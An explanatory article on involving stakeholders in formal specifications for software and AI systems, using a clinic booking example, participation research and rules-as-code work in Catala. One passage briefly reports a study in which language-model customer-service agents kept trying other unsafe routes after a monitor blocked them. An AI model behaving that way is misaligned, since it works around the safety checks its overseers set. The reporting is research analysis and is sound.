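# Stakeholder participation in writing formal specifications for AI and software systems

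## What a specification is and what a proof leaves unchecked

A formal specification states required behaviour in a language with exact meaning, so that a machine can check whether a system meets it. Engineers write specifications for compilers, aircraft controllers, cryptographic libraries and, more recently, systems that contain AI. Stakeholder participation means that people besides the engineers help decide what the specification requires. A stakeholder is anyone who uses, runs, pays for or is affected by a system, including people who never use it. For a hospital's booking software, stakeholders include patients, receptionists and relatives who drive patients to their appointments.

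The case for involving stakeholders rests on a limit of mathematical proof. A proof can show that a program does what its specification requires, but not that the specification requires the right thing.

### Allowed behaviours and wanted behaviours

A specification can be thought of as a set of traces, where a trace is an event-by-event record of one possible run of a system. Let P be the set of traces that a program can produce, S the set that the specification allows, and W the set that the people concerned would accept. Verification means showing that P lies inside S, so that the program never does anything the specification forbids. Validation means comparing S with W. Wayne, in *Why Don't People Use Formal Methods?*, gives a crude example of verification without validation, in which a team correctly proves that its code sorts a list when the customer wanted a soup-delivery service.

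S can differ from W in two ways. A specification is over-permissive if it allows behaviour that people reject, and over-restrictive if it forbids behaviour that they want. It is faithful to the degree that it avoids both errors. A specification can easily make both, because S and W may overlap without either containing the other.

Suppose that a clinic wants every patient on its waiting list to get an appointment within 30 days, and an engineer writes the rule as follows:

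*At the end of every day, no patient on the list joined it more than 30 days ago.*

The rule is over-permissive. It looks like a fair statement of the wish because staff take patients off the list once a clinician has seen them, but a program can also satisfy it by deleting everyone still waiting on the evening of the thirtieth day. A verifier would accept that program, and the proof would be correct. The rule is also over-restrictive. If a patient who will be abroad for six weeks asks the clinic to hold her place, the rule forbids it, even though everyone at the clinic is glad to do so.

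The obvious repair is to follow the patient instead of the list. In temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time, the new rule would run roughly:

*always, for every patient p: if p joins the list, then within 30 days p attends an appointment.*

The program can no longer satisfy the rule by deletion. But the traveller still cannot wait, and the new rule mishandles the patient who recovers and cancels, a case the old rule handled correctly. A program could also satisfy the new rule by never letting anyone join the list. Repairs like this tend to shift both errors at once, which is one reason to recheck the whole rule after each change.

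Specialists miss such gaps too. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes a specification that GPT-4 wrote in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, for a function that finds the elements two lists have in common. The specification required every element of the result to occur in both lists and forbade repeats. Expert reviewers labelled it "strong", yet a function that always returns an empty list satisfies it, because it doesn't require the result to include the shared elements. The clinic's first rule has the same defect, because it limits who may be on the list but leaves out what must happen to them.

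The vocabulary in this field is unsettled. Lahiri calls a specification "sound" if it accepts valid programs and "complete" if it rejects wrong ones, so an over-restrictive specification is unsound and an over-permissive one is incomplete. *Specification Engineering*, the report by Chechik, Kang and colleagues on a September 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, records that one speaker preferred the terms "too restrictive" and "too forgiving". The participants also disagreed about what counts as a specification. Some reserved the word for descriptions of expected behaviour, while others would apply it to nearly any software artefact, including code.

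### Assumptions about the world

The clinic's second rule raises another difficulty because no program can make a patient attend. "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering", a 1997 paper by Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson, addresses this by separating what people want from what a machine can do about it. Zave writes in her own account of the paper that the environment is "the only thing" that matters for requirements. For example, patients want to see a doctor and don't particularly care about rows in a database.

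The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a page for students, lists the paper's definitions. The environment is the part of the real world that the project concerns, and the machine is the computer system that the project will connect to it. A requirement states how people would like the environment to be because of the machine. A domain assumption states how the environment is anyway, with or without the machine. A specification, in this narrower sense, also states a wish, but one that programmers can implement directly. The three stand in a relation that Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), in *A reference model for requirements engineering*, call the Zave–Jackson Validation Formula:

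D, S ⊢ R

The domain assumptions D and the specification S must together suffice to prove the requirement R. For the clinic, the parts might be these:

- R: every patient whom a doctor refers attends an appointment within 30 days of the referral.
- S: within two days of a referral, the program posts the patient a letter with a date inside the 30 days.
- D: letters reach patients before the date in them, patients who receive a letter attend, and a clinician is there to see them.

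Suppose some patients have moved house since they last gave an address. The program posts every letter on time, so it meets S, but the patients who moved never see a doctor. R still follows from D and S, but a valid proof guarantees its conclusion only if its premises are true. Here D is false, so the proof gives no assurance about R.

The name "validation formula" therefore slightly overstates what the formula can establish. Once somebody has written D, S and R in a formal language, a machine can check that R follows from D and S, just as it can check that the program meets S. The formula cannot establish whether D is true of the actual clinic, which requires observation, or whether anyone wants R, which is for the people it concerns to decide.

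Jackson also noticed that specifications tend to blur facts and wishes. A University of Washington teaching slide, *Optative vs. indicative moods*, gives the example of a formula stating that everyone on an escalator is wearing a pair of shoes. The same symbols could express a fact about riders or a rule for them. "Every patient has a current address on file" is ambiguous in the same way. The programmer takes it as a fact to rely on, while the receptionist, who opens the returned post, takes it as a target that the clinic misses every week.

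This gives stakeholders a second role, which an organiser can easily overlook. They can say whether D is true, as well as whether R is what they want. A literature survey, *Domain Knowledge in Requirements Engineering* (2025), finds that validating requirements depends heavily on domain knowledge, and much of that knowledge is held by people who cannot read a formal specification. A consultation that asks only what people want will miss facts about the domain, such as the moved patients.

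### Why validation cannot end in a proof

It would be convenient if validation could itself become a kind of verification. There is a short argument that it cannot, at least not completely:

1. To prove that S matches what people want, one needs a formal statement of what they want. Call it W′.
2. W′ is itself a specification, and somebody had to write it.
3. So W′ may be over-permissive or over-restrictive, and it needs validating in its turn.
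4. To validate W′ by proof, one needs a further formal statement W″, to which the same applies.

The problem of matching a formal specification to what people want is much older than current AI. *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979), which argues against program verification, opens with a passage in which the logician J. Barkley Rosser asks how anyone could show that a precise definition of correctness is the same as his vague intuition of it. For Rosser, "intuition is the final authority". Lahiri makes the point with a term from software testing, "oracle", which means an independent source of right answers. A specification has no oracle except the user. In Zave and Jackson's framework, the basic formal terms get their meaning from informal descriptions called designations. Somebody has to explain in ordinary words whether a telephone call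 counts as an "appointment", and no theorem can show that they explained it badly.

The regress may do little harm when W′ is far shorter than S. Wayne's example is CompCert, a verified C compiler whose specification comes down to the statement that it will never miscompile a program. If a proof can show that forty pages of rules imply one sentence, people can judge the sentence instead of the rules. This is probably among the best uses of proof in this area. People must still judge the formal definitions of the sentence's terms, however. "Never miscompile" depends on a definition of what C programs mean, which someone also had to write.

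The argument rules out a proof of faithfulness, but it still allows evidence, some of it strong. A single trace can refute a rule. If the clinic's staff see the run in which the program deletes a dozen patients on their thirtieth day, they will reject the rule. Acceptable traces are weaker evidence, because even after a hundred of them the next could be unacceptable, and their value depends on how they were chosen. An engineer can also check whether the rule allows a deliberately useless program, such as one that returns nothing or empties the list every night. That test would have exposed the flaws in both the Dafny specification and the clinic's first rule.

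Other checks need no knowledge of W. A tool can look for rules that no program could satisfy at the same time, or for a contradiction between D and S. A contradiction between D and S is worth finding early because, in ordinary logic, contradictory premises prove every requirement. Wayne adds that even when nobody knows exactly what a customer wants, it is safe to assume they don't want crashes or security holes, and engineers can prove the absence of some of these while the other requirements are still being discussed.

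Chechik and colleagues' working group on validation listed testing a formal model and generating scenarios from it among the existing methods, but judged that these have not yet made validation accessible across domains. Validation also takes a lot of work; at the same seminar, Zave presented a formal model of network architecture and reported that 62 per cent of its code serves only validation. Researchers have begun to turn some of these checks into numerical measures of specification quality, though any flaws in the underlying cases carry over to the measures.

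### Whose wanted behaviours

The set W has so far stood for what "people" would accept, as though they agreed. Suppose that in one trace a patient misses two appointments without notice and the program removes him from the list. The clinic's manager accepts this because another patient could have used each empty slot, but the patient objects because his letters went to his old address. A rule that allows the removal is faithful by the manager's judgement and over-permissive by the patient's. A rule that forbids it is over-restrictive by the manager's judgement, and examining the rule itself cannot settle which judgement to use.

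So W has to become a family of sets, one for each stakeholder, and nobody can say whether a specification is faithful until someone has decided whose judgement counts. A specification could allow only what every stakeholder accepts, but the overlap of their sets may be empty or contain nothing that a program could achieve with the clinicians available. It could instead allow whatever any stakeholder accepts, but then most stakeholders will find behaviour in it that they reject. Anything between those extremes needs aggregation, which means combining several people's judgements into one collective decision by a stated rule. The choice of that rule is political, even if the outcome is written as a formula.

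An even earlier question is which people the specification covers. Someone who gave up on getting a referral does not appear in any trace of the booking system, and recruiting participants from the waiting list will miss them too.

### Code and proofs from AI systems

For most of the history of formal methods, proof took the most work, and weak specifications went unnoticed because there were so few proofs. Wayne cites a Microsoft project that produced 5,000 lines of verified code in 3.7 person-years, about four lines a day, which he considers fast. Now that AI systems write code in bulk and are getting better at proofs, the question of what the code ought to do has become correspondingly more important.

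Lahiri gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from a list of numbers. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, a program might keep one copy of each number and return 1, 2, 3, 4, or it might drop every number that occurs more than once and return 1, 3, 4. A human programmer would ask which was meant, or know from the context. A language model picks a reading based on patterns in its training data, and a user who never looks at the code will not notice the choice. Lahiri argues that specifications then become the "primary interface" between human intent and machine behaviour.

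Language models also write specifications, so Lahiri's own evidence does not quite support calling the specification the main thing that humans still contribute. On Defects4J, a collection of real bugs in large Java projects, conditions that models wrote about the outputs of functions caught one bug in eight. On this account, the user still has to judge whether a specification is right, so the human share of the work moves from writing specifications towards validating them.

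That makes validation more important and harder. At the Dagstuhl seminar, Mauricio Castillo-Effen of Lockheed presented preliminary results from a design exercise on search-and-rescue drones, in which AI agents produced well-formed documents but lost track of context and committed to details too early. He called the results "specifictions". A working group at the seminar worried about bias when one model generates both the code and the specification. In the worst case, both would contain the same misreading, and a proof would confirm only that they agree with each other.

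De Millo and colleagues' argument against program verification seems to apply better to specifications than to proofs. They held that verification would fail because no community reads, retells and reuses program proofs as mathematicians do with one another's theorems. They were largely wrong about proofs. Machines now prove "billions of small theorems" every day, according to an article in Communications of the ACM, and nobody has to read a proof that a trusted checker accepts. The same article calls specification the "Achilles' heel" of formal verification. No such checker exists for a specification, and the people concerned have almost no way to find out whether it is any good except by reading, paraphrasing and arguing about it.

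### The view that most specifications do not exist

All of this assumes that there is something for a specification to be faithful to. Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist* argues that for most systems there isn't, even though Galois applies formal methods for clients and would profit if the essay were wrong. The essay grants that some systems (compilers, cryptographic libraries, parsers, microkernels) are "naturally formalizable". Their specifications are mathematically clean and easy to reason about, they have a clear boundary, designers and users broadly agree on them, and they change little as the system evolves. Outside this small group, the essay argues, there may be no precise and coherent specification to write, rather than one that nobody has written yet.

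The essay's main example is PDF, a document format with a well-kept standard and many implementations. Users blame the PDF reader when a file will not open, so every reader tries to repair faulty files, each a little differently. As a result, most of the files in a large collection are neither clearly valid nor clearly invalid. Galois spent several years formalising the format in a project for DARPA, the American defence research agency. According to the essay, the resulting specification neither describes what existing readers do nor settles what they should do.

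A clinic's waiting list fares no better on these criteria, because its boundary is vague, its users disagree, and its rules change with every new policy. The essay also reports a conversation in which a client is asked whether the specification should allow some behaviour and answers that he has never thought about that situation. W therefore has a third region, containing traces that people neither accept nor reject. During validation, people may form a view of such a trace only when asked about it, so the order and wording of the questions could well affect the result.

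This is a strong objection to the hope of one complete specification that captures what everyone wants from a system, but a much weaker one to partial specifications. The essay itself recommends test cases as small, partial specifications that are immediately useful. For example, a clinic can discuss, agree on and verify the rule "The program never removes a patient from the list without a reason that a member of staff has recorded" while much else stays vague. But a partial specification allows everything it does not mention. A proof that the program keeps the removal rule is no evidence that the clinic treats its patients well, and anyone who reports the proof to the public should say so plainly.

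### Guarantees for AI systems

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes the same structure on a larger scale, to give advanced AI systems quantitative safety guarantees. ARIA, a British public research agency, has funded this approach through its Safeguarded AI programme. The guarantees come from three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier supplies a proof that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model, or a bound on the probability that it does. In Zave and Jackson's terms, the world model corresponds to D, and the safety specification is closer to R than to S because it concerns effects in the world.

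The guarantee is therefore only as good as the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system proved safe over n steps is actually safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a thousand and n is a thousand, this lower bound is about 37 per cent. Because no model predicts people well, they suggest a world model that allows a set of possible behaviours and a verifier that checks every one. In the clinic, the 30-day requirement could not have been proved using a model in which a letter may or may not arrive, and the failed proof would have exposed the assumption about addresses.

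Later work has focused on models that machines learn from data. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents whose learned models can be formally analyzed. In *Towards Safe World Models*, Yu (2026) cautions that accurate prediction alone does not make such a model safe to rely on.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank approaches to the safety specification from level 0, no specification, to level 7, a complete encoding of everything that humans might want in every context. Hand-written rules for limited properties are at level 3. If Galois is right, level 7 is incoherent, not just distant. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that "harm", a word many safety specifications would depend on, is vague, and that people disagree in edge cases about whether anyone has been harmed. Their definition of a guaranteed safe system still requires the specification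 to encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, which "should ideally be determined by collective deliberation". The definition leaves open who should deliberate and what rule they should use to decide when they disagree.

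## Choosing which decisions to open and who takes part

No group can deliberate about every line of a specification. Most lines concern technical details, like storage formats and error codes, on which stakeholders such as patients have no particular view. An organiser therefore has to read the draft first and mark the lines that contain a value choice, meaning one on which people could disagree even if they agreed on all the facts. The organiser invites participants after marking these lines, because different lines affect different people.

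### Marking the value choices in a draft

One way to decide whether to open a line of the specification to stakeholders is to ask what would settle a disagreement about it. Suppose two engineers at the clinic disagree about how often the booking program should retry a message that fails to send. A week of test messages will settle the matter, because everyone wants the message to arrive. But the manager and a patient might study the same figures and still disagree about whether 30 days is too long to wait.

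Many lines mix the two kinds of question, and the organiser has to separate them. The table separates them in five lines the clinic's draft might contain, one for each place where value choices tend to go unnoticed.

| Where the choice hides | Line in the draft | What people must decide | What evidence can settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the system measures | A wait begins on the day the clinic records the referral. | Whether days lost before that count as waiting | How many days usually pass before the clinic records a referral |
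| Threshold | No patient waits more than 30 days. | How much delay is tolerable, given the cost of shortening it | How health worsens with delay, and how many clinicians a 20-day limit would need |
| Exception | The program removes a patient who misses two appointments, unless staff excuse an absence. | Which reasons excuse an absence | How often letters go astray |
| Priority between rules | Urgent patients go first, even if others then wait more than 30 days. | How far urgency may override the promise to everyone else | How often the two rules collide |
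| Who falls outside the model | Every patient has one postal address. | What the clinic owes to people without an address | How many such people live in the area |

Thresholds need particular care because they look like engineering. Suppose a model estimates the probability p that a referred patient is seriously ill, and the program treats the patient as urgent when p is above a threshold t. Let a be the harm of fast-tracking someone who is not seriously ill, since another patient loses the slot, and b the harm of delaying someone who is. Fast-tracking does less expected harm when (1 − p)a is smaller than pb, so the threshold should be:

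t = a / (a + b)

Engineers can check whether the estimates of p are accurate, but they cannot measure how much worse one mistake is than the other. If they set t at 5 per cent, they treat a missed illness as 19 times as bad as a wasted slot, even if nobody discussed that number. A panel of patients could probably say more about that ratio than about the value of t.

A dispute over Rekognition, Amazon's face-matching service, was partly about such a number. Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2019), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, describe how the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used the service to compare photographs of members of Congress with a set of arrest photographs. Of the members it wrongly matched, 40 per cent were people of colour, a disproportionate share. Amazon replied that the ACLU had used a lower confidence threshold than Amazon recommends for high-risk tasks. Testing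 can measure how many false matches each threshold produces, but the two sides also disagreed about what the system had to protect. On Dobbe and colleagues' reading, Amazon judged the service by the settings it had agreed with its customers, while the ACLU thought it unacceptable to misidentify people first and correct the error later.

People outside the model are the hardest to notice, because the draft does not mention them. If every record needs a postal address, a homeless man with a referral cannot join the list. In the longer version of *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021) suggest asking which variables a team has left out that people may want to argue about, and which of the included variables prevent someone from raising an objection. For example, if a form offers only four reasons for a missed appointment, a patient with a different reason cannot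 record it.

Whether to build the system is a value choice that does not appear in the draft. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) analysed 80 research papers on AI projects that used participatory methods and found none in which stakeholders could rule out AI. This is partly an effect of the search, since a project whose participants had rejected AI would probably not have become an AI paper. The search is a weaker explanation for another finding, that all 80 projects involved stakeholders in the user interface but only 8 let them contribute to choices such as the model's features, its objective or its decision thresholds. *The EU AI Act in Development Practice* (Hollanek, Pi and colleagues, 2025) describes a toolkit that asks companies early on to show that an AI system would be more effective and desirable than the alternatives.

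### Authorship as power

If nobody marks a value choice as open, whoever writes that line of the specification makes the choice. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) surveys 38 studies of how to specify, verify and enforce safe behaviour in AI agents, which are language models that choose and carry out actions through software tools. It argues that whoever writes an agent's formal safety specification determines which behaviours the agent may carry out and which a monitor blocks. A specification based on company policy may protect the business at its users' expense, while one based on regulation may lag behind what the technology can do.

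For example, an airline might require its booking agent to get a supervisor's approval before issuing any refund, to protect itself against fraud, but not require the agent to tell passengers about refunds the law entitles them to. A monitor would enforce the approval rule on every call but never flag the agent's failure to mention those refunds, and the airline could truthfully announce that its agent had passed formal verification.

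The survey makes this argument in its discussion of ethics, and none of the 38 studies tested it. It seems right about what counts as permitted, but a specification's author has limited control over how a rule is translated and how agents behave once it is enforced. On one benchmark that the survey cites, only 24.8 to 34.2 per cent of language models' translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language had the correct meaning. Stakeholders who write a rule in English and leave the translation to a model may therefore unknowingly share authorship with it. In one study of customer-service agents, a monitor blocked up to 94 per cent of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safely and correctly, because they kept trying other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of both results as very low.

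Automation can also move authorship to people who do not think of themselves as authors. For example, the survey proposes research on inferring specifications from traces labelled safe or unsafe. The labellers would make the value choices case by case, so an organiser would need to ask who they were. As a remedy, the survey suggests public specification libraries that list each rule's authors and versions.

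### Why vagueness about safety needs a political answer

Someone might hope to take the value choices away from authors altogether by finding the correct answer. Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz argue against this hope in the 2021 version of their paper. Developers have to turn a word like "safe" into an exact boundary, but the word does not come with one, just as "heap" does not come with a number of grains. They connect three views of such vagueness with three ways of dealing with it in AI:

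- On one view a sharp boundary exists and we don't know where it is. More information would help, so designers try to learn people's preferences from their behaviour.
- Another view holds that no single scheme can capture all human values. Its supporters tend to favour refusal, the outright rejection of a specification as unsuitable.
- According to a third view, the boundary lies wherever a community agrees to put it. Dobbe and colleagues associate this view with work on fairness, which offers many formal definitions and measures of bias.

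They find each response incomplete. Behaviour can be hard to observe, and observing it may require surveillance. It is unclear whether refusal alone can produce a better system. Definitions of fairness differ between communities, so someone still has to choose one.

Their alternative borrows an idea from the philosopher Ruth Chang. Two options are "on a par" when neither is better, they are not equally good, and the choice between them still matters a great deal. The clinic's promise of an appointment within 30 days and its duty to urgent patients may be on a par. Chang wrote about a single person choosing, and Dobbe and colleagues apply the idea to groups with different interests and unequal power. They conclude that such choices need political deliberation, with channels for dissent before and after the system goes into use.

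Even if a true boundary exists, as a supporter of preference learning could argue, the clinic has to adopt some limit before the program can run, so people will have to choose one until someone finds that boundary. A more serious problem is that the argument shows why a political decision is needed but not how to reach one. Dobbe and colleagues ask developers to include enough perspectives for a legitimate consensus and still arrive at workable requirements, but they give no rule for when to stop including people. If dissent persists, they want not designing the system to remain an option. That option also has consequences, because without a booking program somebody at the clinic still decides the order of names on a paper list.

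### Finding the people a system affects

Traces are a good place to start looking for stakeholders. For each important trace, the organiser can ask who has to act for it to happen, who bears the result, and who would have gained if it had gone differently. For example, when the booking program removes a patient after two missed appointments, the trace involves him, the receptionist who opened his returned letters, the daughter who would have driven him, the family doctor who must now refer him again, and the patient who got his slot. The daughter and the family doctor may never use the program.

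The organiser has to look outside the system's records to find people who never appear in them. Local doctors can say which referrals never led to an appointment. Shelters and interpreters may know people who gave up trying. Public services can have many stakeholders. One researcher whom Delgado and colleagues interviewed counted state agencies, courts, judges, attorneys and IT contractors among the stakeholders of one kind of system. The researcher said children were stakeholders too, although the law did not treat them as capable of making decisions, so an adult would have to speak for them.

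The usual shortcut is to begin with whoever is easy to reach. Another interviewee's team did this and later regretted it, because it had left out the people the project was supposed to benefit.

### Selection by interest, by expertise and by lot

Few processes can include everyone on the list, and the way an organiser picks participants limits what they can claim to represent.

Selection by interest means inviting people the system affects, or organisations that speak for them. Participatory design, a tradition with roots in workplace labour organising, often seeks out marginalised people. A patient who lost her place can explain how a rule harms someone in her position, which the other participants may not know. She cannot claim that most patients agree with her, and neither can a patients' association unless it has some way of finding out what its members think.

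Experts take part because of what they know, so they are well placed to check the domain assumptions and fill in the last column of the table above. Their expertise need not be professional, since the receptionist knows more about returned letters than the consultant does. But knowing the facts does not tell experts what other people want. A cancer specialist can say how a month's delay affects a tumour, but not whether a patient would accept a week's delay to keep the same doctor.

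Selection by lot produces a mini-public, a group that resembles a population, learns about a question, discusses it and recommends an answer. Delgado and colleagues trace the method to deliberation theory, in which a random sample represents the range of views in the population. Members can claim to show roughly what the public would think if it had time to study the question, but not to include everyone the rule affects most. If 1 per cent of the population has no fixed address, the chance that a random group of 40 includes no such person is 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67 per cent. For a group that makes up 5 per cent of the population, the chance of having no member on the panel is still about 13 per cent. The organiser can reserve seats for small groups, but the panel then resembles the population less closely. People who accept an invitation may also differ from those who decline.

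These strengths suggest choosing the method separately for each line of the specification. For the clinic, selection by interest seems best for exceptions, where the knowledge of a few people in unusual circumstances matters more than the number of participants. Experts should test the assumption that letters arrive. Selection by lot is most justified where everyone pays and anyone might become a patient, as with the 30-day limit.

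Selection was mostly less deliberate than this in the projects that Delgado and colleagues reviewed. Project leads picked the participants in 74 of the 80 projects, often through personal contacts or from volunteers. Six projects built relationships with a community that then helped to choose participants, and three kept community members involved throughout. Whoever chooses the participants has power over a specification, as its authors do.

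### Degrees of influence

An invitation says little until it states what the participants can change. Sherry Arnstein's "A Ladder of Citizen Participation" (1969) ranks ways of involving citizens by how much power they gain. Citizen control is at the top, and consultation by itself counts as tokenism. Delgado and colleagues combine the ladder with later work into four modes, which would look like this at the clinic:

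- Consult: the clinic asks patients to rank limits of 20, 30 and 40 days, and the manager decides.
- Include: a panel of patients discusses the same three limits, hears from clinicians and gives its view.
- Collaborate: patients and an engineer draft several versions of the rule together, and the manager picks one.
- Own: the patients decide how to run the process, which lines to discuss and what the final rule will be.

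Shared control lies between the last two. For instance, the manager and the panel might each hold a veto, so that a rule changes only if both agree.

Deciding which options to offer can matter more than choosing among them. Patients who are asked only to rank three limits have no way to say that the clinic starts counting too late, even if that bothers them more than the limit itself. Critics call it "pseudo-participation" when people can only select or evaluate options that someone else has defined.

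Delgado and colleagues do not claim that ownership is the right goal for every project. Patients may not want to own the clinic's message formats. There are also decisions the organiser has no power to share, such as the rules for French housing benefits, which come from legislation. So it makes more sense to state how much influence participants have over each marked line than over the whole process. The Democracy Levels framework offers a more detailed scale for decisions about AI.

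### What developers report doing

Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, compared the hopes for participation with commercial practice. They read 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, none of them private companies. Documents from 26 of the organisations recommended participation as a way to shift decision-making power, particularly towards affected communities. The researchers then surveyed 130 AI practitioners, mostly about one system each had worked on, and interviewed ten of them for about an hour each.

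Only 11 per cent of the practitioners said they involved stakeholders to give affected people agency, whereas 58 per cent wanted to understand stakeholders' needs. Typical end users took part in 58 per cent of cases and outside subject experts in 23 per cent. About 32 per cent of respondents expected their system to affect people who do not use it, but just 11 per cent involved such people. Similarly, 28 per cent expected effects on the general public, but 4 per cent involved members of the public.

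The study's appendix lets us estimate how often developers involved a group when they expected an effect on it, which those percentages do not show. Of the 42 respondents who expected an effect on non-users, about 6 involved them, and of the 37 who expected an effect on the public, about 3 involved it. Kallina and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in involvement between these respondents and those who expected no such effect. With so few cases, the test could easily have missed a real difference, but involvement was rare in both groups.

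For a specification, the timing of participation matters as much as the choice of participants. The most common methods were prototype tests (42 per cent) and usability tests (41 per cent), which usually come after someone has fixed the system's purpose and main features. None of the ten interviewees reported setting a system's objectives with its intended users or with non-users it would affect. Eight said that what stakeholders wanted could conflict with their organisation's commercial interests. One had warned managers of serious risks to a vulnerable group and found that they were concerned only about bad press.

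The sample limits how far these results generalise. Ninety-nine respondents came from Prolific, a website that recruits research participants. Prolific could not filter for AI practitioners directly, so the researchers relied on screening questions. In the whole sample, 82 per cent were men, 84 per cent lived in Europe, and more than three quarters had worked on AI systems for three years or less. The advertisement mentioned stakeholder involvement, so it probably attracted people who already cared about it. If so, practice elsewhere may be worse. The survey did not ask about formal specifications, whose technical language could well make early involvement even rarer.

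### Token participation and three replies

Participation can also do harm. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, warn of "participation-washing", in which a show of involvement makes a project look fairer than it is. They point to urban planning, where engagement procedures often legitimise injustices in how a city uses its space. *Participation in the age of foundation models* (2024) summarises their three forms of participation. Participation as work includes supplying the data that trains a model, sometimes without consent or payment. Participation as consultation includes one-off focus groups. Participation as justice means a lasting relationship in which a community helps decide whether and how to build the system.

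The criticism is therefore that participation takes something from people and gives nothing back, and that it changes nothing. *From Fitting Participation to Forging Relationships* (2024) describes both problems: people become data points with little or no benefit to themselves, and companies co-opt participatory work. Outsiders also have trouble telling good cases from bad. Delgado and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Birhane and others, *Power to the People?*, which found no clear consensus on the minimum standards for assessing a participatory method.

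Some practitioners argue that limited participation is better than none. One of Delgado and colleagues' interviewees used this argument to defend short sessions, admitting that "when I say participatory, I mean two hours". The argument is fair if the session turns up a fact such as the returned letters, but it fails if the organiser then cites the session as proof that patients agreed to the rules, because patients who object later will find it harder to get a hearing than if nobody had asked them.

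Paying participants addresses the complaint that organisers take from them, but not the complaint that nothing changes, since an organiser can pay people well and still ignore them. Kallina and colleagues paid their survey respondents based on the local living wage, which is a reasonable minimum for an afternoon spent on a clinic's rules. They leave open how best to reward the public and representatives of at-risk communities for taking part in AI development.

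A right to refuse gives participants some power, provided that refusing is safe. Dobbe and colleagues ask whether people can withdraw fully from a system, whether withdrawing is risky, and whether they have an alternative. A patient whose town has only one clinic cannot realistically withdraw, so she needs more say in the rules. Participants can also refuse collectively, as when a panel says that the program should never remove anyone from the list automatically. An organiser who wants to allow this has to ask the panel before the engineers build the feature.

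The remaining reply is to state in advance what effect participation will have. One of Kallina and colleagues' interviewees described pressure to "try and get the answers that we want", and a promise made before the answers arrive is harder to evade. The clinic could promise to adopt whatever limit between 20 and 40 days the panel chooses, and to publish its reasons within a month if it rejects an exception the panel proposes. If the manager will not make such a promise about a particular line, that line is not open, and the manager should say so in the invitation.

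## Turning existing law into a specification

A legislature may already have decided parts of a draft specification. If a statute sets the clinic's waiting limit at 30 days, neither the manager nor a panel of patients can change it, and the engineers must write a program that follows it. Governments and researchers call this "rules as code". A specification that matches the statute seems to have public authorisation already, because the statute was debated and passed by elected representatives whom voters can replace.

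How far this argument goes depends on how much the statute settles. *The Specification Problem of Legal Expert Systems* (Merigoux, 2022) distinguishes laws that prescribe a process from laws that constrain a result. An income tax law mostly prescribes a process, because it sets out the steps from a declaration to an amount owed. The law on Parcoursup, the French system that matches students with universities, constrains a result when it requires each university to admit a minimum percentage of students with state scholarships. Many algorithms could meet that percentage, so the requirement authorises only a partial specification, and somebody else has to decide the rest.

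Rules as code is therefore best suited to laws that prescribe a calculation, such as tax and benefits laws. If translators add their own choices even when translating these laws, they will probably add more with other laws.

### Code beside each article

Catala is a programming language for laws of this kind. Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko designed it with lawyers, who chose its keywords (*Catala*, 2021). A Catala file contains the text of the statute, with each paragraph followed directly by its code, so a reader can compare the law and the code one paragraph at a time.

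The language also handles exceptions the way statutes do. Programmers usually list special cases first and end with a rule for everything else, while legislators state the general rule first and qualify it later, sometimes pages later. Section 121 of the US tax code, for example, lets people who sell their main home exclude the profit from their taxable income. A later paragraph caps the exclusion at $250,000, and another raises the cap to $500,000 for married couples who file jointly and meet certain conditions.

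Catala represents the cap as a default with exceptions. In simplified notation, a default has the form

⟨e₁, …, eₙ | c : v⟩

where v is the general value, c is the condition for using it, and e₁ to eₙ are the exceptions. The program looks at the exceptions first:

- If exactly one exception applies, it supplies the result.
- If no exception applies and c is true, the result is v.
- If no exception applies and c is false, the default gives no result.
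- If two or more exceptions apply, the program stops and reports a conflict.

For the cap, v is $250,000, c is always true, and the paragraph on couples is an exception that sets the cap at $500,000. A single person who makes a $400,000 profit on the sale of a house pays tax on $150,000 of it, while a couple who make the same profit and meet the conditions pay no tax on it.

If the programmer forgets to mark the couples' paragraph as an exception, both caps apply to the couple, and the program halts instead of silently picking one. Merigoux and colleagues treat such a halt as a sign that either the programmer has made a mistake or the law has a serious flaw. Exceptions can also have their own exceptions, and they found examples in real statutes.

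Other questions produce no error message, so someone has to notice them. Section 121 requires the seller to have owned the home and lived in it for two of the past five years. A programmer must know how many days make up two years, and whether the seller must have owned the home and lived in it during the same years. A tax regulation answers the first question by fixing a year at 365 days. The answer to the second, that the periods need not overlap, is only implicit in the paragraph.

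A lawyer and a programmer write Catala code together. The French agencies that Merigoux and colleagues studied divided the work instead. Lawyers described the rules in ordinary language, and programmers coded from the description, often without going back to the statute. Staff interviewed at one agency said that the descriptions were often ambiguous and that programmers spent hours on the phone with the lawyers. Working in pairs is also slow. Four two-hour sessions covered about 15 per cent of Section 121, though that part includes its most used exceptions.

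The researchers also proved that the most delicate step in Catala's compiler, which turns defaults into ordinary code, preserves their meaning. The proof does not show that the Catala text matches the statute, so the lawyer and the programmer still have to check that.

### An omission in French family benefits

Merigoux and colleagues tried the Catala language on French family benefits, which depend on a household's income, location and number of children. The rules are in 27 articles of the Social Security Code and in executive orders. The Catala version came to about 1,500 lines, including the text of the law.

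They first ran test cases through their program and the government's online benefits simulator, and found no differences. The simulator had no option for a child in the custody of social services, so they read its source code, which belongs to an open-source project called OpenFisca. They found that the code omitted article L755-12, which exempts families with one child in France's overseas territories from the income cap. The code was corrected after they reported the omission.

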